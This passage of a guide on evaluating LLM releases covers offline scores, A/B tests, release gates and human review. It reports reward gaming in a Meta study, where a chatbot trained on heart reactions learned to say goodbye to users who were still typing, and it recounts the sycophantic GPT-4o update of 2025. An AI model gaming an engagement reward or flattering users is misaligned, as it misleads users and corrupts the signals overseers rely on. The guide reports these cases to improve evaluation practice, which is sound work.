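where μ_S and μ_Y are the average true offline and online effects of changes of this kind, C is the covariance between those effects, V is the variance of the offline ones and σ is the standard error of the new offline measurement. The chance that the change has no benefit or does harm is Φ(−m(x)/s), where s is the standard deviation of the online effect that remains once x is known and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

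In Schultzberg's invented example of a support agent, offline effects average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 2, and online effects average 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared correlation between them is high, at 0.6, and the offline standard error is 1 point. Even so, a measured offline gain of 2 points predicts an online gain of only 0.19 points and leaves a 19% chance that the change doesn't help. The offline gain must reach 2.94 points to bring that risk down to 10%. The team can safely drop a change if its measured offline effect is below −3.02 points. Only 14% of changes clear the upper threshold and 6% fall below the lower one, so the other 80% still need an A/B test.

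A team that plots its past A/B results against its offline scores will usually see a weaker relationship than the true one, because both measurements are noisy. In this example, noise would reduce the squared correlation from its true value of 0.6 to an observed 0.24. Subtracting the known measurement variances corrects for this, but it doesn't remove judge bias. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new version, a true offline gain of 2 points can appear as a small loss.

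Mixing different kinds of change can make a useless offline score look predictive. Suppose switching to a larger model always raises both the offline score and resolution, while prompt edits have small, unrelated effects on the two. The correlation across all changes is strong, but it doesn't help in choosing between prompt edits. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation is zero within each of two groups and 0.81 when they are combined.

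Schultzberg's only real data come from 183 headline tests by the news site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Both the ratings and the click rates were fairly precise, but the corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. To ship without a test, a change would have needed an offline gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would have needed a test. Upworthy's headlines often worked by withholding information, so a clarity score was unlikely to predict clicks. The result shows that the method can reject a bad predictor, but not how often a team will find a good one.

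Even offline scores that predict A/B results well can become less predictive over time. Once a team ships changes with large offline gains without A/B testing them, it stops learning whether those changes work. Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random sample of them anyway.

### Meta's audit of 489 comparisons

The largest direct evidence comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, September 2026) reports how well an offline score predicted the results of A/B tests of a conversational assistant. It covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments. Some candidates were training checkpoints and others had different system prompts.

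The score is based on a classifier, a language model trained to predict whether a user will return for a new session within six hours of a conversation. Each candidate answers 4,832 stored prompts, and the researchers subtract the control's average classifier score from the candidate's. They then predict the change in engagement using a weighted sum of four features known before the test, including this difference and whether the candidate's capability tier is higher than, lower than or the same as the control's.

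The team fitted the formula to earlier experiments and then froze it. Of the 489 comparisons, 286 include data used in development. Another 90 came from the first five experiments after the freeze, which exposed a fault in the raw score. The main test used the remaining 113, from the next eight experiments.

The score makes a call, up or down, when its interval excludes zero. A call is correct if the A/B test found a significant effect in the same direction over seven days. As with word overlap, F1 combines precision, here the share of calls that are correct, with recall, here the share of significant online effects that the score correctly called:

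F1 = 2 × correct calls/(all calls + significant online effects).

The calibrated score predicted a significant effect in 75 of the 113 comparisons, and 58 of those predictions were correct. The A/B tests found 68 significant effects, so F1 is 2 × 58/(75 + 68), or 81.1%. For the other 17 predictions, the A/B test found no significant effect in either direction.

| Comparisons | Number | F1, raw score | F1, calibrated score | Wrong-direction calls, raw | Wrong-direction calls, calibrated |
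|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |
| Different capability tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |

The improvement over the raw score comes almost entirely from comparisons between tiers. The classifier got 31 of its 32 calls on these comparisons wrong, and the formula corrected it by taking the tiers into account. In the first batch after the freeze, the tier feature alone gave the right direction for all 22 comparisons between tiers. However, a team has little need for an elaborate offline evaluation to learn which of its models is more capable.

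Agreement within a tier was weaker. The calibrated score's F1 was 3.7 points higher than the raw score's, but resampling whole experiments gave a range of 0 to 11.1 points, so the gain is uncertain. Results are slightly worse with the first batch included. Over 146 same-tier comparisons, the calibrated score yielded 54 calls, and the A/B tests confirmed 25 of them. Within-tier agreement is what matters for the shop, because its 12 checkpoints all come from the same model. It also matters for Meta, which uses the score mainly to choose checkpoints and prompts for testing, since most of those comparisons are within a tier.

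Still, none of those 54 calls was in the wrong direction. It is reasonable to use a score like this to choose which checkpoints to test first, even if fewer than half of its predicted effects turn out to be large enough to detect. Zero errors here does not guarantee zero errors in future, because many comparisons shared a control group and the same-tier comparisons used in development included two wrong-direction calls. The researchers computed every prediction before its experiment ran, but they chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after seeing the outcomes.

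Li and colleagues also compared their score with five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, on 157 comparisons from seven experiments. They describe these as a mixture of model-based judges and rule-based checkers and identify them only by letter. The calibrated score had an F1 score of 72.4% and the raw classifier had 55.0%. Evaluators A, B and C had 46.7%, 45.8% and 43.9%, D had 16.7% and E had zero. The figures for A and B are approximate because the researchers recovered them from screenshots.

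Unsurprisingly, a classifier trained to predict return visits predicts engagement better than other tools do. Evaluator E may be very good at a different task, such as checking whether answers are correct. But the comparison shows that a team can't assume its existing judge predicts user behaviour.

The choice of test conversations also mattered. With a budget of 1,000 classifier calls, scoring one reply in each of 1,000 selected conversations gave an F1 of 68.2%. Using 250 conversations and having a simulated user continue each for three more turns gave 79.8%. However, the researchers picked the best setting on the same data, and in a broader comparison simulated turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with a range of −6.7 to 23.7. Simulated turns are worth trying for a support assistant, since a customer's second message often shows that the first answer didn't address their question.

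### Training a model to earn hearts

A year earlier, another group at Meta had reported an even closer match. Users of the company's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, and about 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions. For each of ten versions of the chatbot, they averaged the model's predictions over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is a strong correlation.

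None of the ten versions had been trained to earn Love reactions. The researchers then trained three new versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted Love reactions, and tested them on users.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
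| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to a warm goodbye, and in the training data replies with "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one, so the models learned to end conversations. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

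Versions with higher predicted scores still received more Love reactions. The researchers had found that these reactions generally correlated positively with helpfulness, but optimizing heavily for them reduced helpfulness. In an A/B test that measured only Love reactions, the worst version would have won by a wide margin.

The smaller gain, 9.7%, is also less certain than the paper suggests. The researchers assigned users to versions but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent. If repeated prompts from the same users raise the variance by just 17%, that gain is no longer significant. The 28% gain would still be significant if the variance rose eightfold.

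### Engagement and benefit

Both Meta studies predict user behaviour, but neither shows that users are better off. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Their label doesn't distinguish users who return within six hours because the assistant was useful from those who return because it wasn't. They recommend using the score to decide what to test, and basing launch decisions on randomised experiments and human review.

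For the shop, a return visit is usually a sign of failure. A customer who writes again within six hours probably still has a problem, so a score trained on Meta's label would favour the checkpoint that leaves more customers confused. Every team needs to work out what a behaviour means in its own product before predicting it.

Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week. This reasoning has the weakness Schultzberg describes. People who enjoy a chatbot give Love reactions and also come back, but training a model to attract those reactions won't necessarily make more people come back.

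Engagement can still be useful evidence when people would endorse it on reflection. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM judge used at Snap to rate how relevant advertised products were to each user's interests. In all four A/B tests, the new version had a higher relevance score and brought more clicks and purchases, so the tests couldn't show whether the score would have identified a worse one. The largest rise in clicks, 0.35%, also came from a version with one of the smaller relevance gains.

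The shop can measure customer benefit more directly by tracking outcomes that matter to customers, such as whether the refund arrived when the assistant said it would. It can also have reviewers grade a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which version wrote the replies. If checkpoint 7 resolves more requests but reviewers find more false promises in its replies, its resolution rate may be higher only because customers haven't yet discovered that the promises were false.

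### Testing with little traffic

If 500 customers write in each week, a four-week test gives 1,000 per version and can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points. That is too coarse for choosing between two good checkpoints, but it can reveal a serious failure. Rydberg argues that a small test that catches only large regressions is better than no measurement, which is sensible as long as nobody takes the lack of a significant result as proof that the new version does no harm.

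Testing only the affected customers can help much more. Suppose a new checkpoint improves refund replies, which make up a fifth of requests, and raises their resolution rate from 70% to 75%. Detecting the resulting 1-point gain across all customers takes 33,600 customers per version, while detecting the 5-point gain among refund customers takes 1,344. To get that many refund customers, the team has to wait for about 6,700 customers per version, a fifth of the 33,600. The two groups stay comparable only if the team selects refund customers by what they asked, not by how the assistant replied.

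A small team can also save its tests for large changes by combining several improvements into one release. A 5-point gain is far easier to detect than five separate 1-point gains, though the team won't learn which improvements worked.

A canary release takes even less work. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* describes sending a small share of traffic, say 10%, to the new version and automatically returning to the old one if the live metrics get worse. With 500 customers a week, that share is 50 people, and the margin of error on the weekly difference in resolution rate is about ±13 percentage points. The canary will catch a version that crashes or can't find orders, but not one that gives a few more wrong deadlines. To catch those smaller errors, the shop can run the new version on live requests while showing customers only the old version's replies, and have reviewers compare the two.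 This tests the new version on current questions without exposing customers to its mistakes, but it can't show how they would have reacted to its replies.

Replacing the customers with a language model is the riskiest option. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports a trial on the Upworthy headlines that used GPT-4o-mini, as Schultzberg did, but asked it to predict the click rate. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect that the headlines had on people. Correcting them with flexible statistical models trained on past tests closed the gap to within sampling error, but a simple linear correction failed. Headlines are an unusually easy case because the texts are short, the outcome is yes or no, and there are thousands of similar past tests. The correction also assumes that the predictions relate to human behaviour in the same way for the new change as for the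 old ones, which a team can check only by testing the new change on people. Spotify still recommends such predictions for filtering out weak ideas, but calibrating them requires a history of tests on real users, which a team with little traffic is unlikely to have.

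## Combining the four layers into a release decision

By the end of testing, the shop has dozens of numbers about its three finalists, some better than the current version's and some worse. It needs a rule for turning them into one decision, preferably written down before anyone sees the results.

### Averages, gates and rankings

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight for its importance and adds up the results. A sequence of gates approves a model only if it meets every threshold. A third method uses gates to remove unacceptable models and then ranks the rest. The table applies all three methods to invented scores out of 100.

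| Measure | Weight | In service | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's need met | 40% | 70 | 78 | 72 | 74 |
| Tone | 20% | 75 | 88 | 78 | 80 |
| Format | 20% | 90 | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| Refund deadlines right | 20% | 96 | 84 | 96 | 97 |
| Weighted average | | 80.2 | 84.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 |

A has the higher average even though it gets 16% of refund deadlines wrong, four times the rate of the version in service. If a fifth of the shop's 5,000 weekly customers ask about refunds, A would give 160 customers the wrong deadline each week instead of 40. Changing the weights is a poor remedy because, with the other weights kept in proportion, deadlines would have to count for more than 42% of the total before A's average fell below that of the version in service.

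A fails a gate requiring 95% of deadlines to be right. B and C both pass, so the choice between them depends on their averages, and C's is better.

*Alteron (2026)* compared successive versions of text classifiers and flagged 16 regressions in particular behaviours, 11 of them serious enough to block a release, even though some of the versions had improved overall.

There is still a good case for averaging the scores. Combining several noisy scores cancels some of the noise, and one test on the combined score produces fewer false alarms than a separate test on each. The weights also show how much of one quality the team would give up for another, whereas a gate at 95% rejects 94.9% but treats 95.1% the same as 100%. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) accept in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that a single combined measure removes conflicts between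 results. But they point out that designing one takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that it usually leaves out the outcomes that must not get worse.

For most teams, the best choice is to apply gates first and then rank the models that pass, as long as the gates cover only faults that no gain elsewhere could excuse. The shop might have gates for wrong deadlines, wrong refund amounts and leaked customer data, and include tone and format in the average.

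### How false alarms build up

Suppose a team runs 20 independent tests for harm, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that a harmless model sets off at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The usual correction divides 5% by 20 and tests each measure at 0.25%, which brings the overall chance back to 4.9%. But it also makes real harm harder to detect.

Such a gate passes every model that the team can't prove harmful, so a small or noisy test makes release easier. A non-inferiority gate reverses the burden of proof by passing a model only if the confidence interval rules out a drop larger than some tolerance.

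*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared a gate that looks for proof of harm with a non-inferiority gate, in simulations with 32 groups of requests and 512 examples in each. The tolerance was 2 points, and one group had truly fallen by 2.2. The proof-of-harm gate released this model 99.7% of the time, and the non-inferiority gate 2.6% of the time. A drop so close to the tolerance is nearly impossible to detect, so the proof-of-harm gate would release a model with a serious fault less often than 99.7% of the time. The paper also calculates a case with a true drop of 20 points, a tolerance of 5 and a standard error of 10, in which the proof-of-harm gate releases the model 56% of the time and the non-inferiority gate less than 0.1%.

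When a model must pass every non-inferiority test, the significance level needs no correction, because a harmful model must pass the test for the metric it made worse. But good models will often fail at least one test. If a harmless model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the allowed 20% risk of missing a good change among the ten guardrail metrics and the success metric. Each test then needs a 98.2% chance of passing a good model, which takes about 2.3 times as much data.

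### Setting the thresholds

A team should base a threshold on the harm it can accept, but the sample size limits how strict that threshold can be. The shop has 400 refund requests among its 2,000. If the old and new versions disagree on 6% of them, the standard error of the difference is √(0.06/400), or 1.2 points. An equally good version will then pass a non-inferiority gate 80% of the time only if the shop tolerates a drop of about 3 points. With ten such gates, the tolerance would have to be 4.6 points. A tolerance of 1 point on a single gate would require about 3,700 refund requests.

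Release gates that ignore sample size can block a version because of chance variation. *LLM Readiness Harness (2026)* tested gates on support-ticket workflows by deliberately damaging the prompts. Removing key safety rules lowered the share of answers that followed policy by 93 to 97 percentage points, and the gates blocked those versions. They also blocked a version whose policy score had dropped by 2 points on one dataset. Each dataset had only 60 tickets, so 2 points is about one ticket, and a gate that sensitive would often block a harmless version by chance.

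Gains also need to exceed a margin. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied what happens when a team accepts every update that scores higher on validation data. Of the accepted gains of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were not improvements on new data, compared with 0% to 4% of gains above 2 points. Sunaryono's gate selects an update on one part of the data, tests it on another, and accepts it only if the lower end of the interval exceeds a margin. This reduced the share of false improvements from 12.5–25.6% to at most 1.7%, including on 12 clinical tasks. The models were conventional classifiers, so the percentages may differ for language models, but most decisions used about 1,800 labelled examples, close to the shop's 2,000 requests.

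Testing several candidates makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a team tested 100 harmful candidates at the 5% level and released any that passed. It released a harmful one 97.5% of the time, but only 3.0% of the time when it divided the 5% threshold by 100. The shop should pick one finalist first, test it on fresh requests, and keep the old version if the finalist fails. Acceptable losses also add up across releases. Five releases that each lose 3 points leave customers 15 points worse off, so the shop should compare every candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the latest one.

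### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of conflicting layers is the update OpenAI withdrew after it made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

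The good offline results meant little here because none of the release tests measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The A/B test tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which could rise because users enjoyed the flattery. The expert testers raised vague concerns about tone and style and felt that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable response from users.

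Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised that problems with personality, deception or reliability could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the update won an A/B test against several other candidates, partly because users were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If they are right, the testers had identified the fault, but the company had no rule that made their finding count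 in the release decision.

The restored version was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. Comparing a new version with the current one can't reveal a fault they share, which is another reason to have some absolute standards.

### When unease should stop a release

This is one case, and people remember it because the testers were right, so it doesn't show that testers' objections should always decide a release. Nobody has published how often expert testers object to models that turn out to be fine.

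Suppose 10% of the models that pass every numerical test have a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 70% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 models, they will object to 7 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so 28% of their objections will be right. That is too low to justify a permanent veto but high enough to justify a delay. If investigating would reveal the fault, a delay is worthwhile whenever releasing a faulty model would do more than about 3.6 times as much harm as waiting, which is surely the case for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

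An objection is more likely to be right when more than one tester raises it. If three testers each had these error rates and judged independently, an objection from at least two would be right 46% of the time. Testers, like raters, should record their views before discussing them so that their judgments stay independent.

The team can use the delay to measure what is causing the unease. Suppose two of the shop's staff find the new assistant pushy. They should collect examples and agree on a definition, such as urging a customer to accept a replacement after the customer has asked for a refund. Reviewers then compare the two versions' replies to 100 requests, without knowing which version wrote which, and choose the pushier reply each time. If they choose the new version's reply 61 times or more, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. At $5 per comparison, this costs $500. After checking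 an LLM judge against the reviewers, the shop can use it to count the behaviour in every later version.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, did something similar on a larger scale when users complained that GPT-5 felt colder than GPT-4o. It had 490 people compare the models in 850 conversations without knowing which was which.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI has since built the missing sycophancy test. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on stored prompts fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The similar drops are encouraging, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, so the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score captures.

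More than 170 mental health experts helped with an October 2025 update, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced simulated conversations in which a distressed user responds to the model's messages. For GPT-5.5, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, a step similar to the opt-in trial phase it had said it might introduce.

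The most useful addition for other teams is simulated deployment, which OpenAI describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the candidate write a new one and counts undesired behaviours. Across several GPT-5 models, the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92% of the time. The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still uses adversarial testing for those.

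OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that, with the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in online experiments. It released the model and committed to investigating the difference.

For a rare and serious harm, the investigation should have come before the release. There are arguments for releasing first. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and the new score was still above the 85.2% that a version from May had scored. The online experiments also looked for bad replies, whereas the 2025 test had mainly measured approval. But "we did not observe an increase" is the weaker kind of gate, and OpenAI gives no interval showing how large an increase the experiments could have ruled out.

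### How other developers combine their evidence

Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends different methods for different stages of a product's life. Automated tests run on every change, and A/B tests are for significant changes once there is enough traffic. After release, the team monitors live use, sorts through user feedback constantly and reads a sample of conversations every week. Formal human studies are mainly for calibrating LLM judges and assessing subjective qualities.

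The guide compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are in different places. If four layers each missed 30% of faults independently, fewer than 1% would get past all four. The comparison fails when the layers miss the same faults. In the GPT-4o case, the new training reward and the A/B test both depended on users' approval, so flattery was unlikely to show up as a fault in either.

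Anthropic also separates regression tests, which a model should pass almost every time, from capability tests, which should start out hard. Regression tests work well as gates that block a model if it fails, and capability scores work well for ranking models.

At Dropbox, Kulkarni and colleagues give their checks three levels of authority over a release. A missing citation blocks a change. Failing a numerical target, such as answering 95% of requests within five seconds, blocks deployment. Scores for tone and style are only tracked on a dashboard. About 150 standard queries run on every proposed change, and engineers check 5% to 10% of the regression tests by hand for each release. The system is clear and cheap to run, but a model as flattering as the GPT-4o update could pass it, because a poor tone score doesn't block a release.

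Under its rule for A/B tests, described by Schultzberg and colleagues, Spotify ships a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test. No metric may be significantly worse, and the experiment itself must pass every check for faults.

### What to check when two layers disagree

Many disagreements between layers are only noise. For example, the judge might show a 2-point gain while an A/B test with 1,000 customers per version shows a 1-point loss. The A/B result has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the two are compatible. When the difference is too large to be noise, the cause depends on which layers disagree.

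| Layers | Usual meaning | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric and judge | The rule rejects valid wording, or the judge lacks a fact that the rule uses | Whether the program read both outputs correctly, then 20 of the disputed answers |
| Automatic metric and human review | The metric covers only part of quality, or the test is faulty | The reference answers and the task instructions |
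| Automatic metric and A/B test | Users don't care about the metric, or the stored requests are out of date | The metric's score on conversations from the A/B test |
| Judge and human review | The judge favours length or style, or the reviewers didn't check the facts | Whether both had the same source and rubric |
| Judge and A/B test | Speed or later behaviour matters more than the text | The judge's verdicts on conversations from both groups |
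| Human review and A/B test | Users like something that harms them, or reviewers' taste differs from theirs | Whether the A/B outcome measures benefit or only approval |

The more expensive layer isn't always right, but human review can catch errors in an automatic metric. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Anthropic reports that a researcher then found faulty tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With those problems fixed and a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%.

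When OpenAI checked its factuality judge for GPT-5, people agreed with the judge on 75% of claims. Inspection of the disagreements suggested that the judge tended to find more of the real errors than the people did. A team that reviews such disagreements should hide which verdict came from the judge, since a confident explanation can sway the person who settles the dispute.

If the team can't explain a disagreement in time, it should decide based on how serious the possible harm is. The shop can release a model despite an unexplained drop in its format score, but not despite an unexplained rise in wrong refund amounts.

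### A plan for three kinds of project

A team without live traffic can start with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, as Anthropic recommends. With 50 tasks, it can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, but early changes are often that large. The team can also use public conversations as a partial substitute for its own. OpenAI's simulations were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used 100,000 public conversations, compared with 1.75 when they used its own recent data.

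High-stakes uses need much larger samples, because the team has to show that dangerous answers are rare. If reviewers find none in n random cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no dangerous answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software (2026)* also proposes a fixed set of critical cases that is rerun whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.

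In the table, "blocks" means that a layer's result can stop a release, "ranks" means that it can only be used to choose between acceptable models, and "approves" means that it determines the final decision once nothing has blocked the model. The shop's A/B sample is large enough to detect a 2-point gain.

| Layer and its question | Shop | Team without live traffic | Medical or other high-stakes use |
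|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic metrics: has anything checkable broken? | Every checkpoint; 2,000 requests; blocks | Every change; 20 to 50 tasks at first; blocks | Every change to model, prompt or documents; all critical cases; blocks |
| LLM judge: which version answers better? | Every checkpoint; 2,000 requests; ranks | Every candidate; several hundred written or public requests; ranks | Every candidate; at least 3,000 cases; ranks, and blocks until specialists explain any serious regression |
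| Human review: is it acceptable, and what did nobody think to measure? | Three finalists; 356 ratings each and 100 conversations in all; ranks and blocks | Each release; 200 ratings and 100 conversations; approves | Each release; specialists review 3,000 random cases and write adversarial ones; approves |
| Live test: are people better off? | One finalist; 8,400 customers per version for four weeks; approves | After approval; a few dozen invited users; blocks wider release | After approval; a small supervised trial in which a specialist checks every answer; blocks wider release |
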